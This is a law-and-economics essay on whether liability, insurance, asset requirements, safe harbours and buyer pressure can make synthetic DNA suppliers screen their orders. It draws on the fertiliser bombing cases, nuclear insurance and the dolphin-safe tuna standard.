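The chance of escaping a lawsuit supports the same conclusion for DNA, though less clearly for machinery. Engelhardt and Maurer assume that a court can identify whose product went into the weapon. That is plausible for a pump with a serial number, but a gene has no maker's mark, and an attacker might order pieces from several suppliers, join them, and grow copies in his own laboratory. He might also never be caught.

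In Shavell's model, this uncertainty multiplies the effect of limited assets. If the $10 billion company thinks it has only a 1 in 4 chance of being sued, its expected loss falls by three quarters and it spends $4 million on checks instead of $9 million. If it thinks the chance is 1 in 100, it behaves like the $100 million company and spends nothing.

Only administrative cost clearly favours liability. Lawsuits cost nothing until something goes wrong, whereas regulators would have to inspect suppliers every year, even if no one ever attacked. This advantage is bigger when disasters are rarer.

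Shavell thought that practice fitted his four considerations fairly well, because societies mostly leave ordinary accidents to the courts and directly regulate serious hazards to health and the environment. Made-to-order DNA has the features of the hazards that societies regulate, but governments have mostly left it to the courts, as they do ordinary accidents.

Shavell finds that combining liability with regulation is usually best. A regulator who can't see each firm's circumstances has to set one standard for everybody, and the fear of a lawsuit pushes the most dangerous firms to do more than the standard requires. The regulator can then set the standard somewhat lower. This benefit disappears when liability is weak enough. The $10 billion company will never spend more than $9 million for fear of a lawsuit, however dangerous its customers are, so if the law already requires it to spend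 $99 million, the threat of a lawsuit adds nothing.

A private standard, too, has to produce nearly all the precaution by itself when an industry's suppliers are judgement-proof, and the pressure to adopt it has to come from somewhere other than the courts.

### The fertiliser cases

Liability also fails when a court decides that the supplier owes nothing, even if it could pay. American courts ruled this way in two fertiliser cases in the 1990s.

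In February 1993, terrorists set off a truck bomb under the World Trade Center in New York and killed six people. They had made the explosive largely from urea, a common fertiliser. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which owned the towers, sued Arcadian and other manufacturers, arguing that they could have used additives to make the product harder to detonate. A trial judge dismissed the case, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999).

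The appeals judges held that the manufacturers had no duty to guard against such an attack because it was not legally foreseeable. In their view, a few earlier incidents, mostly abroad, made such a bombing only a remote possibility. They also reasoned that the terrorists had turned a harmless product into an explosive, and that this deliberate crime broke the chain of causation between the sale and the deaths.

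The bomb that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in April 1995 contained ammonium nitrate, another fertiliser. Victims sued ICI Explosives, accusing it of letting explosive-grade material be sold to farmers. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a different federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case. Under Oklahoma law, a stranger's crime generally relieves the seller of responsibility unless the seller should have recognised a high risk of it. The court thought that such a bomb was difficult to build and that too few people could do it to create a high risk. The victims lost because of this rule rather than because the company lacked money, since ICI Explosives belonged to Imperial Chemical Industries, then one of the largest chemical companies in the world.

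This reasoning makes sense for ordinary crime, where a seller could hardly do business if it had to answer for every rare misuse, but it fits weapons of mass destruction badly. The court asked how many buyers might misuse the product, while an economist would multiply that small probability by the harm. In the example, even a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster is an expected loss of $100 million, and a single buyer could cause the disaster.

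Courts might decide differently now. In 2003 a federal judge in New York allowed victims of the September 2001 attacks to sue the airlines and Boeing, whose cockpit doors the hijackers had got through, because he thought a jury could find the danger foreseeable. In 2005 a jury held the Port Authority 68 percent responsible for the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, after hearing that its own advisers had warned about a car bomb in the garage. New York's highest court later overturned that verdict, but on the ground that the Port Authority, as a public body, was immune. DNA suppliers have heard warnings about misuse for two decades, some from their own trade associations, so they would find it harder than a fertiliser company to argue that nobody could have expected an attack, though the question seems never to have reached a court.

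Governments may also rescue the firms afterwards. Within two weeks of the September 2001 attacks, Congress limited the airlines' liability to the amount of their insurance. A firm that expects such a rescue has less reason to be careful, an effect that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) calls "charity hazard".

### Compulsory insurance

The usual remedies for judgement-proof firms work only if the firm is legally liable. An insurer pays only what its customer owes, and a rich parent company does not help victims who have no claim. After the fertiliser cases, a legislature that wanted to use these remedies for dual-use goods would probably first have to make suppliers liable by statute.

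Given such a law, the government could require every supplier to carry insurance. Suppliers wouldn't buy enough voluntarily. If the $10 billion company bought $1 trillion of cover, 99 percent of its premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Shavell shows that a firm that cares only about its average profit would buy no cover.

Compulsory insurance works well if the insurer can see how careful the firm is. A fully insured company that spent $99 million on safety checks would pay a premium of about $100 million, while one that spent nothing on them would pay $10 billion. So the company would spend the $99 million, as a social planner would, regardless of its own assets.

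Compulsory insurance makes things worse if the insurer can't see what precautions the firm takes. The firm pays the same premium whether or not it checks its customers, and someone else pays for the disaster, so it stops checking. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that this can happen even when the cover falls well short of the harm and a disaster would still bankrupt the firm. For example, someone with $200,000 who pays a $30,000 premium has only $170,000 left to lose, so they take less care.

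Shavell observed that insurers can check physical safety devices more easily than the quality of staff training. An insurer could confirm that a DNA supplier had installed screening software, and could send it test orders. The insurer would have more trouble judging whether the employee who handles a suspicious order asks the customer good questions or accepts the first plausible answer.

Pricing the risk is harder still, because insurers normally set premiums from past claims, and there are none for a pandemic that began with a mail-order gene. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, thinks nuclear power shows a way around this and proposes a similar scheme for AI developers. Nuclear insurers have too few accidents to rely on statistics, so they have engineers inspect each reactor, and they model how it could fail. They also pool their money, because no single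 insurer could bear the loss. The law makes the operator alone liable, whether or not it was at fault, and caps the amount.

To price the risk that an attacker will get DNA from a supplier, an insurer has to predict which supplier the attacker will choose, and that depends on how careful all the others are. A reactor accident, by contrast, depends on things like faulty valves and tired operators. When a lax supplier opens, a strict one's premium should fall sharply because attackers will go to the lax firm instead, and the lax firm's premium should rise to match. Only an insurer that can compare the whole industry could set prices this way. Insurers' experience with deliberate attacks is also discouraging. After September 2001, many stopped covering terrorism or raised the price steeply, until Congress agreed in 2002 to share the losses.

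Trout argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap on liability. He thinks a cap does little damage to incentives because bankruptcy already limits what a firm pays, so a cap well above the firm's assets is an improvement as long as insurance covers the gap. U.S. nuclear operators' insurance and shared contributions come to roughly $16 billion per accident. In the example, a supplier with that much coverage and an insurer that watched it closely would spend about $12 million on checks, only $3 million more than the uninsured $10 billion company.

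Trout suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would make firms shrink their business without making them more careful. In the example, however, raising the cap from $200 billion to $1 trillion increases the supplier's spending from about $44 million to $99 million and cuts the chance of a disaster by more than half. This result depends on an assumption about how quickly extra checks stop helping, which nobody has measured for mass-casualty risks.

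Nuclear insurance has also strengthened the industry's private rules. According to Trout, utilities that want cover from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer they own, have to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's self-regulatory body. The institute has real influence over its members. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and to the public regulator, and the company's top two executives lost their jobs. Insurers could play a similar role for DNA by refusing to cover any supplier that ignored the industry's screening standard. The standard could then be enforced without relying on large buyers or the courts.

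Insurers don't always take this role. Trout's later article lists cases in which they underpriced risks to win customers or settled for box-ticking. He now works for a company that insures AI systems, so he has an interest in the argument, but he still concludes that a broad, loosely drafted insurance requirement would be the worse option for that industry. He prefers a narrow one that covers catastrophes and bars firms from insuring themselves through a company they own.

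Small suppliers would suffer most from compulsory cover, because the premium, like expected damages, is a fixed cost that they would have to recover from few orders. Some start-ups would have to close. Shavell (2005) argues that a firm can borrow against its future profits, so if it still can't afford a premium that reflects the harm it risks, society is better off without it. That conclusion depends on accurate premiums. If insurers add a large margin because they don't know how likely an attack is, they will drive out some suppliers that ought to stay.

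### Minimum assets

A government could instead bar any supplier with less than a set amount of money. This requires no insurer or estimate of the risk, and it removes the firms that would take the least care. But as Shavell points out, it does nothing to improve the behaviour of the remaining firms. A minimum of $10 billion would exclude nearly every DNA company, and the rest would still spend only $9 million on checks.

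A minimum asset requirement also excludes firms that should be allowed to operate. Shavell imagines a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but whose expected losses are only $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would shut out an owner who could easily pay the $100,000 and would have taken reasonable care. He proves that the best minimum is always lower than the possible harm, and that a well-chosen insurance requirement works better than an asset minimum whenever insurers can observe care. When they can't, either may be better.

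A modest minimum capital requirement might still help with thinly funded subsidiaries. Their owners can meet it by putting in more capital, which gives them more to lose, and it would cost an established company little. But a start-up could find it impossible to raise even $20 million just to hold in reserve.

### Making others pay

The law can also hold a richer party liable for harm the supplier causes. Shavell says this reduces risk when that party has assets of its own at stake and some control over the supplier.

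Parent companies fit that description best. A parent can see how its subsidiary screens customers and can order it to do more, so making the whole group liable would remove the protection a group gets from putting a risky trade in a separate company. Small independent suppliers have no parent, so they would be unaffected. Groups might respond by selling their riskiest businesses to small independent owners.

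Lenders are a less promising choice. A bank can read a supplier's accounts but has little idea whether it investigates suspicious orders, so it would mostly protect itself by charging more interest. Like an insurance premium, the extra interest leaves the supplier with less to lose and may make it less careful. Start-ups, which depend most on outside money, might find it hard to borrow at all.

Criminal penalties don't depend on wealth. Executives who might ignore a lawsuit that could only bankrupt the company may still fear prison. Shavell cautions that criminal punishment is costly for society. For dual-use goods, a prosecutor would also have to show that the executive did something clearly wrong, which is difficult where no law specifies how thoroughly to check an order.

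Buyers have the money that suppliers lack. If drug companies with $500 billion between them had to pay for any disaster that began with one of their suppliers, they would want about $70 million spent on checks in the example. They would want the same amount if they kept half the value that a shutdown would destroy, but liability would give them a reason to want the checks even if they didn't fear a shutdown.

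Such a law would be strange, however, because it would make the drug company pay just because a terrorist had bought from the same supplier. Only a statute could create this duty, since a court that excused the maker of the ammonium nitrate would be unlikely to hold the maker's other customers liable. Shavell also cites work showing that parties made liable in this way may protect themselves by keeping less capital in the exposed business. Drug companies could do that by ordering DNA through their own small purchasing firms, or they could avoid the duty altogether by making DNA in-house.

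## What following a standard does to a firm's exposure in court

A supplier that can't pay for a disaster can still lose everything it owns in a lawsuit, so it has some reason to care how a court would judge its conduct. Lawyers on both sides of a negligence case use private standards to argue about how much care is reasonable, and they have many to choose from. Maurer reports that the United States had an estimated 25,000 to 50,000 private standards by the late 1980s.

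### Custom as evidence of care

The leading American case arose in March 1928, when the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York and a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The weather bureau had broadcast a warning the evening before, and the captain of the *Montrose* testified that he would have taken shelter if he had heard it, but neither tug had a working radio. The sets on board belonged to the captains, and the tugs' owner neither supplied nor checked them. Only one company on that coast equipped its tugs with radios, so the owner could argue that it had done what most of its competitors did.

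In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the federal appeals judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway. He thought common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a new device, and courts have the last word. He didn't need to go that far, because practice among the tug companies was mixed and he found it enough that some of them had thought radios necessary.

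A DNA supplier that follows its industry's screening rules could still lose a negligence case, for example because a competitor is more careful. Suppose nine suppliers compare customers' names with a list and a tenth also telephones the customer's laboratory. After a disaster, victims could use the tenth firm's practice to prove that the calls were feasible and affordable. The other nine therefore have a reason to want a standard that doesn't require the calls.

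Courts have mostly kept to Hand's view. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, reviewed 107 American decisions that discuss industry standards. Compliance almost never decided the case for the defendant, and non-compliance alone rarely decided it for the victim. They found the cases by keyword search and used only reported decisions, so the survey can't show how often a standard sways a jury or leads to a settlement.

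A standard's value as evidence depends largely on what a lawyer wants to prove with it. Mississippi's supreme court held that a standard published in 1975 could not by itself show what the industry knew in 1974, but a federal appeals court let an expert rely on a later standard to show that a safer design had been feasible. Courts also consider whether a standard applies to the defendant, and some have rejected workplace rules written for employers as evidence against a manufacturer.

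### A partial shield and a partial sword

*Swords and Shields* (Marchant, 2025) argues from several decades of cases that following a private standard gives a firm some protection in court, and that failing to follow one counts against it to some degree. The protection is strongest against punitive damages, which courts add to compensation when a defendant acted recklessly. Courts in Georgia, for instance, generally refuse punitive damages against a firm that followed the relevant safety rules and industry standards, unless it knew about a remaining danger and ignored it, or resisted a safer design to save money.

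Protection from punitive damages is worth a lot to a carmaker, but very little to a supplier of dual-use goods that has too few assets to pay a large judgment. If a disaster does $1 trillion of harm, ordinary compensation alone will bankrupt the supplier.

Even carmakers don't seem to be persuaded by the legal protection that following a standard offers. Their engineers helped write several safety standards for self-driving vehicles, yet Marchant found that no manufacturer had publicly committed to any of them. He wants courts to give the standards more weight so that firms have a reason to commit. Marchant has a stake in standards because he chairs a committee that is writing one on how organisations govern AI, but his finding about carmakers counts against the protection that standards now give.

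### Joining, weakening and keeping quiet

The $10 billion company in the earlier example expects to pay $10 million in damages. If following a standard halved its chance of losing in court, the standard would be worth $5 million to it, before counting the cost of any extra checks. That might persuade a firm to adopt the standard if the rules cost little to follow.

Following a standard protects a firm more in court as more firms join, because courts give more weight to a standard that the whole industry accepts. The first firms to join get little protection, so a standard may need some other push to get started. Once most firms have joined, a jury can compare those that stay out with all their competitors.

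Firms that join a standard and then stop following it also take a legal risk. In one case in Hurwitz and Lu's survey, the plaintiff's experts said that a company had advertised its compliance with a standard without testing for it, and the judge allowed their opinions as evidence on negligence and breach of warranty. A supplier that claims to screen every order but doesn't gives victims similar evidence. This risk discourages firms from signing up without complying, but only if somebody investigates after an attack and identifies the supplier.

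Members can reduce that risk by writing a standard they are sure to meet. Engineers from the industry usually dominate the committees, and Marchant admits that the result may favour their employers. He thinks that outside members and rules requiring consensus limit the bias, and that a victim's lawyer can attack a lax standard in front of the jury. Under Hand's ruling, following a standard doesn't guarantee protection, so firms have less reason to write a weak one. But having outside members can also count against a standard in court. A Wisconsin court upheld the exclusion of a ladder standard partly because the committee included people from outside the industry, so the standard was not evidence of the industry's own custom. Marchant calls that decision wrong-headed.

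Firms may also avoid putting internal policies in writing because those policies can be used as evidence in court. A supplier with a strict written policy and one careless employee may look worse than a supplier with no policy. In *When Less Liability May Mean More Precaution*, Dana (2010) describes a similar problem with nanotechnology, which uses engineered materials thousands of times thinner than a hair. A manufacturer that tests its product for health risks may create the only evidence that could link the product to an injury. Dana argues that manufacturers are most likely to avoid testing if victims would probably never trace the harm without that research and the law penalizes firms only for risks they knew about.

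Both conditions could hold for DNA. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the $10 billion company faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster, and that a court would hold it liable one time in ten if it kept no records of its decisions on suspicious orders. Its expected loss is $1 million. Keeping records would help its staff notice patterns and cut the chance of a disaster by a fifth, but would also raise the chance of liability to four in ten. The expected loss would rise to $3.2 million, so the company keeps no records, even though they would reduce the expected harm to society by $200 million.

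### Suing the body that wrote the standard

A trade association that writes a standard can itself be sued. Verbruggen (2019), in *Tort liability for standards development in the United States and European Union*, explains that in both jurisdictions an association is generally liable if it fails to take reasonable care and so causes foreseeable physical harm. Proving that the association caused the harm is hard because someone else made the product. Victims may still try if the manufacturer is insolvent or the association has better insurance. Victims of an attack that used DNA from a supplier unable to pay damages would have the same reason to sue the association.

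The best-known example of a standard setter held liable is the National Spa and Pool Institute, an American trade association that suggested minimum depths for swimming pools. It neither checked whether builders complied nor punished those who didn't. According to *Damned for Their Judgment* (Heidt 2010), a jury found the institute's standard negligent after a diver struck the bottom of a pool. In 2000, a Washington appeals court upheld an award of $11 million, of which the institute owed $6.6 million. The institute went bankrupt, and by late 2002 it faced more than $50 million in damages. Ordinary insurance for associations doesn't cover bodily injury.

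Heidt thinks such verdicts are unfair because a deeper pool protects divers but makes drowning more likely, so different juries can condemn the same standard as too shallow or too deep. He wants courts to protect associations that make these trade-offs in good faith.

His argument is weaker for screening standards. Stricter checks on DNA orders raise costs and delay research, but they rarely injure anyone, so nearly all lawsuits would push toward more care. The danger is that an association would avoid the lawsuits by writing no standard. A small group of DNA companies could hardly survive even one claim the size of the pool institute's, and might decide that publishing a standard wasn't worth the risk.

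### Protection by statute

Legislatures can offer firms more certainty than the courts do, and the United States has done so for terrorism and for nuclear power.

Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002, after the September 2001 attacks, because companies feared that lawsuits would ruin them if their security equipment failed to stop an attack. A seller applies to the Department of Homeland Security, which examines whether the technology works and how much insurance the seller can reasonably buy. If the department approves, the seller's liability for a terrorist attack is capped at the amount of that insurance, and victims can't collect punitive damages. A higher level of approval creates a presumption that the seller isn't liable at all. Victims can overcome that presumption only by proving that the seller acted fraudulently or with wilful misconduct when it submitted information to the department.

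The Act covers devices, services and software whose purpose is to prevent or detect terrorism or limit the damage it causes. Screening software for DNA orders could plausibly qualify. Ordinary made-to-order DNA would not, since its makers don't design it to stop terrorists. A DNA supplier that used approved software might have a defence if victims blamed the software, but not necessarily if they blamed the supplier's staff for ignoring a warning.

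The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps nuclear operators' liability and requires them to carry insurance up to the cap. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, updated in July 2025, gives the current amounts. The owner of each power plant buys $500 million of private insurance, for an average of about $1.5 million a year. If the damage from an accident exceeds that coverage, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total. A court can add 5 percent to these contributions, for a maximum of a little over $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress has promised only to consider further relief. The Act now runs until the end of 2065.

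The shared layer gives each owner a financial interest in everyone else's safety. An accident that did $10 billion of harm would cost the owners $100 million per reactor, so a company with ten reactors would owe $1 billion for a plant it had never run. Because the owners split the bill equally (Congressional Research Service, 2025), an operator can't reduce its share of another plant's accident by being careful, but it can press the other operator to improve. Three Mile Island didn't test this arrangement, because the insurers paid about $71 million and had $140 million available without it.

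Small DNA suppliers couldn't copy the nuclear scheme's shared layer, because most of them could never pay a bill that large. Even the nuclear scheme treats small plants differently. The government itself promises up to $500 million for reactors below 100 megawatts, according to the American Nuclear Society.

### What a safe harbour would do for dual-use suppliers

In the earlier example, the $10 billion company's checks and expected damages come to $19 million. If a safe harbour freed it from all liability, it would pay only for the checks that the approved standard requires. It would adopt any standard that costs less than $19 million and refuse a stricter one that costs more.

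| Firm's assets | Spends on checks without a safe harbour | Most expensive standard it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Nothing | $1 million |
| $1 billion | $2 million | $5 million |
| $10 billion | $9 million | $19 million |
| $100 billion | $31 million | $62 million |
| $250 billion | $49 million | $99 million |

A safe harbour that requires the most expensive standard a firm would accept halves the chance of a disaster. But, as under a negligence rule, a firm must be worth about $250 billion before it would accept a $99 million standard.

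The protection also means that the threat of lawsuits gives firms no financial reason to do more than the standard requires. If the approved standard costs $5 million, the $10 billion company cuts its spending from $9 million to $5 million, and the chance of a disaster rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 600. The outcome depends almost entirely on the people who approve the standard. Suppliers will lobby them for a cheap one, and officials who know less than the industry about costs and techniques may find it hard to refuse. Approvers also have to update the standard as attackers learn to get around it.

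A partial safe harbour limits the damage from a bad standard. If following the $5 million standard only halved the company's liability, the company would spend $6 million, but it would also refuse to follow any standard costing more than about $16 million. Texas protects against weak rules in another way. Its law presumes that a car meeting federal safety standards is not defective, but victims can argue that the standard was inadequate to protect the public. A Michigan statute was far more generous to drug companies. As the state's supreme court read it in 2003, it protected them from liability for federally approved drugs, with a few exceptions.

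Supporters of safe harbours can fairly argue that protection won't make judgement-proof suppliers much more careless, because the threat of lawsuits prompts little care from them anyway. The $100 million company spends nothing on checks without a safe harbour, so even a $1 million standard is an improvement. A uniform standard may also work well when attackers seek out the least careful supplier. If it raises a small supplier's spending from $2 million to $5 million while a large one's falls from $31 million to $5 million, the public may still be safer, because attackers who could tell the two apart would have gone to the small one anyway. This second argument fails if attackers choose suppliers at random.

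Dana proposes a more careful bargain, in which firms that test their products would be protected from lawsuits claiming they should have tested more, but not from lawsuits claiming they ignored a danger they had found. The government would oversee the tests, the public could see the main results, and every firm would have to carry insurance, with a subsidy for those that took part. If the scheme covered DNA suppliers, a supplier could keep full records of suspicious orders without fear that victims would use them to argue that its screening was too limited. It would still be liable if the records showed that its staff had recognised a dangerous customer and shipped the order.

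All these proposals offer relief from a liability that dual-use suppliers may not face, given the fertiliser cases. If the $10 billion company put its chance of having to pay at 1 in 100, it would spend no more than $1 million on following a standard. A safe harbour, like compulsory insurance, would probably need a statute that first made suppliers liable.

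## How large buyers impose a standard on their suppliers

Courts put little pressure on suppliers of dual-use goods, so Engelhardt and Maurer look to the suppliers' customers for pressure. A drug company that fears a ban on synthetic DNA can refuse to buy from any supplier that doesn't screen its orders, and if the company buys enough, the supplier has to start screening.

### Why a supplier can't afford to lose an anchor firm

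In all six of Maurer's cases, many small suppliers sell to at least one anchor firm. The suppliers have large fixed costs, such as equipment, training, research, or years spent winning customers, and earn little on each sale, so they have to sell a lot to stay in business.

In a hypothetical market, buyers order 100 large batches of DNA a year. A supplier earns $1 million on each batch after the cost of making it and has fixed costs of $15 million a year, so it must sell 15 batches a year to break even. That volume is its minimum efficient scale.

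A supplier that sells 20 units makes a profit of $5 million. If a customer that buys eight of them leaves, the supplier sells 12 and loses $3 million a year. It could try to recover the loss by charging $250,000 more for each remaining unit, but that would give its other customers a reason to leave too. The departing customer only has to buy its eight units elsewhere, which Maurer calls a nuisance that can lead to slightly higher prices. The supplier would therefore accept a standard that cost it almost $5 million a year rather than lose this customer.

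Large buyers already use this leverage for ordinary commercial purposes. Under a "preferred supplier" agreement, a supplier makes large concessions on price and quality in return for steady orders, and the buyer can cancel if the supplier doesn't perform. The buyer could also use the agreement to require the supplier to screen its customers.

A large buyer's leverage depends on being able to switch suppliers. It can't credibly threaten to leave if every other supplier is working at full capacity or only one firm can make the product. Its leverage also depends on buying enough to repay suppliers for following the standard. Coffee growers feared that Western companies would never buy enough coffee grown to the industry's common code to cover the cost of compliance. Maurer thinks they may have been right, because the companies' demand was only about a fifth of the compliant supply. He warns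 that the standard could disappear if growers let their compliance lapse.

### Which buyers want a strict standard

Buyers who fear a shutdown disagree about how strict the standard should be, because some would lose more than others. In Proposition 6 of their model, Engelhardt and Maurer identify which buyers want more precaution.

As before, a buyer wants the standard tightened until the extra cost equals the value of a better chance, τ, that the industry stays open. If *x* is the number of units it orders and *p* is the price, that happens when

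profit / x = τ(r) × p′(r) / τ′(r)

where p′(r) and τ′(r) are the amounts by which the price and the chance of survival rise as *r* rises. The right-hand side is the same for all buyers and normally increases with *r*. So the buyer with the higher expected profit per unit bought wants the stricter standard.

For example, suppose a new screening rule would add $10 to the price of a gene and reduce the chance of a shutdown by 1 in 1,000. A drug company that expects to earn $50,000 from each gene it orders would gain $50 per gene on average and pay $10, so it would favour the rule. A testing laboratory that earns $2,000 per gene would gain only $2, so it would oppose the rule. Buyers would favour the rule if they earn more than $10,000 per gene.

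Engelhardt and Maurer illustrate the proposition with a formula in which a research project succeeds with probability x/(x + 1) if the company orders x units. At a price of 1 per unit, a company whose product would be worth 16 orders 3 units and expects a profit of 9, or 3 per unit. A company whose product would be worth 100 orders 9 units and expects a profit of 81, or 9 per unit. Engelhardt and Maurer conclude that the larger company wants a stricter standard only if it is larger by a certain margin. That condition seems to come from an algebra error that includes the money a buyer saves by ordering less after a price rise but omits the resulting drop in its chance of success. With both included, the company with the more valuable product always wants the stricter standard in this example.

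The result concerns profit per unit, but a buyer's power over its suppliers depends on how many units it buys. A contract laboratory might be the biggest customer in the market and earn very little on each order, so it could force a strict standard on its suppliers but would not want to. A small biotechnology company with one extremely valuable drug would want a strict standard but buy too little to impose one. A private standard needs buyers with both large orders and a lot to lose. Drug companies are plausible candidates, though nobody seems to have measured their profit per gene.

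### Binding the supplier's other customers

A drug company benefits from screening only if the supplier screens its other customers, since the drug company already knows that it isn't planning an attack itself. The company therefore needs an all-customers clause, under which the supplier must apply the standard to every customer or lose the contract. (The economic papers call this a "single-homing clause".) Engelhardt and Maurer say that such clauses are common in industries such as drugs, coffee and clothing, where large, visible companies fear being linked to unethical suppliers. Suppliers may not resist much, because running one set of procedures is often cheaper than running two.

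Proposition 7 holds that large buyers may be able to use this clause to impose their preferred standard on a whole industry, even when other buyers object. Engelhardt and Maurer support this by describing a contest between a large buyer that wants a strict standard and a small buyer that wants a lax one. Each announces that it will deal only with suppliers that apply its own standard to everybody.

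A small buyer needs only one supplier that will serve it on lax terms. It benefits if all the others are strict, because its risk of a shutdown falls without it paying for the reduction. Even one lax supplier is a danger to a large buyer.

Suppose that every supplier has adopted the strict standard and the small buyer is refusing to buy. A supplier that dropped it would lose its share of the large buyer's orders and win all of the small buyer's. Its orders would cost less to fill, but its expected disaster costs would rise, and so would the volume it needed to break even. In the case that Engelhardt and Maurer graph, the supplier can't reach that volume, so it keeps the strict standard. The other suppliers do the same, and the small buyer ends up buying on strict terms.

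This shows that the outcome is possible, but the diagram depends on two special assumptions. One is that the small buyer orders exactly as much as a supplier loses from the large buyer by switching. Engelhardt and Maurer assume this "in the interests of simplicity" and suggest that the small buyer's orders might well be smaller. They could also be larger. If the large buyer split 60 units among 12 suppliers, each would sell it five. A small buyer that wanted 20 units could quadruple the sales of any supplier willing to switch.

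The other assumption matters more for weapons. In the diagram, a supplier's cost of production is ½x²r, which is zero when it sells nothing. The formula leaves out rent, machinery and salaries, so expected liability is the supplier's only fixed cost. By these formulas, a supplier that drops from a standard of r = 3 to r = 1 needs about 2.4 times the sales to break even. If there are ten suppliers and attackers can tell which one is lax, it needs nearly eight times the sales, because it then bears the whole risk. But if suppliers expect to pay only 1 percent of the harm, the volume they need falls by 90 percent, and if they expect to pay nothing, a lax supplier can break even at any volume. The argument for Proposition 7 is thus weakest when suppliers are judgement-proof.

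Engelhardt and Maurer write that their specific case suggests the outcome is common, but a single case can't show this. They leave the general conditions to future versions of the paper. The proposition is more convincing when it includes ordinary fixed costs. Maurer adds them back in his later article, though without the mathematics.

### How many buyers it takes

Buyers who want a strict standard can impose it if they account for so much of the demand that the remaining buyers can't keep even one lax supplier in business. Maurer calls this share the critical mass and says its size depends on the structure of the market.

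In the invented market of 100 units, a supplier needs to sell 15. If the buyers who refuse the standard hold only 12 units between them, a supplier that specialised in serving them would lose $3 million a year. The refusers then have to buy from strict suppliers or go without. Refusers with 15 units could just keep one lax supplier open, so the critical mass is 85 percent. In general it is

1 – (minimum efficient scale / total demand)

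The risk of a disaster can lower the critical mass because it acts like a fixed cost. If four suppliers together face a 1 in 25,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, each would expect to pay $10 million under full liability. With $15 million of ordinary fixed costs as well, each needs to sell 25 units to break even, so the critical mass falls to 75 percent. Buyers who refuse the standard and purchase 20 units between them could no longer keep a lax supplier open.

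A lax supplier might face higher liability costs, since attackers would seek it out. If it ran no checks and had a 1 percent chance of a disaster, it would expect to pay $10 billion under full liability and could never open. The courts would then have kept it out of the market without any action by the large buyers. If the supplier has only $100 million to lose, the same 1 percent chance costs it an expected $1 million. It then needs 16 units, and the critical mass is again 84 percent.

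| Market | Fixed costs, including risk | Earned per unit | Units a lax supplier needs | Critical mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk of paying damages | $15 million | $1 million | 15 | 85% |
| Each supplier expects to pay $10 million | $25 million | $1 million | 25 | 75% |
| Lax supplier has only $100 million to lose | $16 million | $1 million | 16 | 84% |
| Thinner margins, no damages | $15 million | $500,000 | 30 | 70% |
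| Cheap small-scale production, no damages | $1 million | $1 million | 1 | 99% |

A stricter standard needs wider support, at least when most of its cost rises with the number of orders, because a lax supplier saves more by skipping the checks. If the strict standard costs $250,000 per unit, a lax supplier that charged the market price would earn $1.25 million per unit and could survive on 12 units, which were too few before. Even at the same price, honest customers might prefer the lax supplier because it delivered faster and asked fewer questions.

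Large buyers can also pay other buyers to accept a strict standard. Engelhardt and Maurer expect suppliers to charge customers different prices, so that firms that want the standard in effect subsidise those that don't. Suppose the firms that refuse it buy 20 units a year and the standard raises the price by $50,000 a unit. If the large buyers compensate the buyers of six units, at a cost of $300,000 a year, the remaining 14 units can't support a lax supplier. But any buyer could pretend to oppose the standard to get the discount.

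This arithmetic is in some tension with Maurer's description of the industries where private power works. Small, numerous suppliers are easy to bully one at a time. But if a market supports hundreds of them, each must be able to survive on a tiny share of demand, and so could a lax one. The critical mass falls well below 100 percent only if each supplier needs a substantial share of the market, which leaves room for just a few. The example has room for at most six 15-unit suppliers. Tuna and lumber differ on this point, and they had different results.

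### Tuna

In the eastern Pacific, yellowfin tuna swim with dolphins, and fishing crews caught the tuna by surrounding the dolphins with nets. According to *A History of the Tuna-Dolphin Problem* (Ballance, Gerrodette and colleagues, 2021), this killed an estimated 550,000 dolphins in 1961 and 133,000 in 1986. After American television showed an activist's undercover film of the killing, consumers organised a boycott. In April 1990 StarKist and its two main rivals, which together held 84 percent of the American market, announced that they would no longer buy tuna caught this way.

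The US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service concludes that the canners' action "dictated the outcome for the whole market." Fishing crews could either catch tuna on lines or take their nets to the western Pacific, where tuna and dolphins don't swim together. Most American boats moved there, although it cost them more and they had to unload their catch in new places. For a time shops sold both dolphin-safe tuna and other tuna, and the dolphin-safe kind earned a premium of $400 a ton. Then the other kind all but disappeared from American shops.

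Shoppers seem to have paid little for the change. The price of tuna fell from $2.35 a pound in 1980 to $2.12 in 1999, not adjusted for inflation, though nobody knows what the price would have been without the change. *Can Eco-Labels Tune a Market?* (Teisl, Roe and Hicks, 2002) found that the labels altered what consumers bought, so the canners had a commercial reason to care about them.

According to Maurer, suppliers also applied the canners' stricter rule to their other sales, because this was cheaper than keeping separate facilities for customers who didn't care about dolphins. Twenty years later, 471 companies in 67 countries had joined the scheme. Earth Island Institute (2025), the campaign group that runs it, now counts more than 800.

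Dolphin-safe tuna is the clearest success for buyer power, but the government was pushing in the same direction. Congress wrote a legal definition of "dolphin-safe" in 1990. The United States also banned imports from countries whose boats killed too many dolphins and, from 1992, the sale of tuna that failed the definition. The USDA Economic Research Service says the effect of the label can't be separated from that of the law. Maurer thinks the law mattered little, because industry practice doesn't seem to have changed after the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against the American label in 2012. That inference is weak, because the United States kept the label and tightened its rules several times until the WTO accepted them. Ballance and colleagues report that the definition stayed the same throughout.

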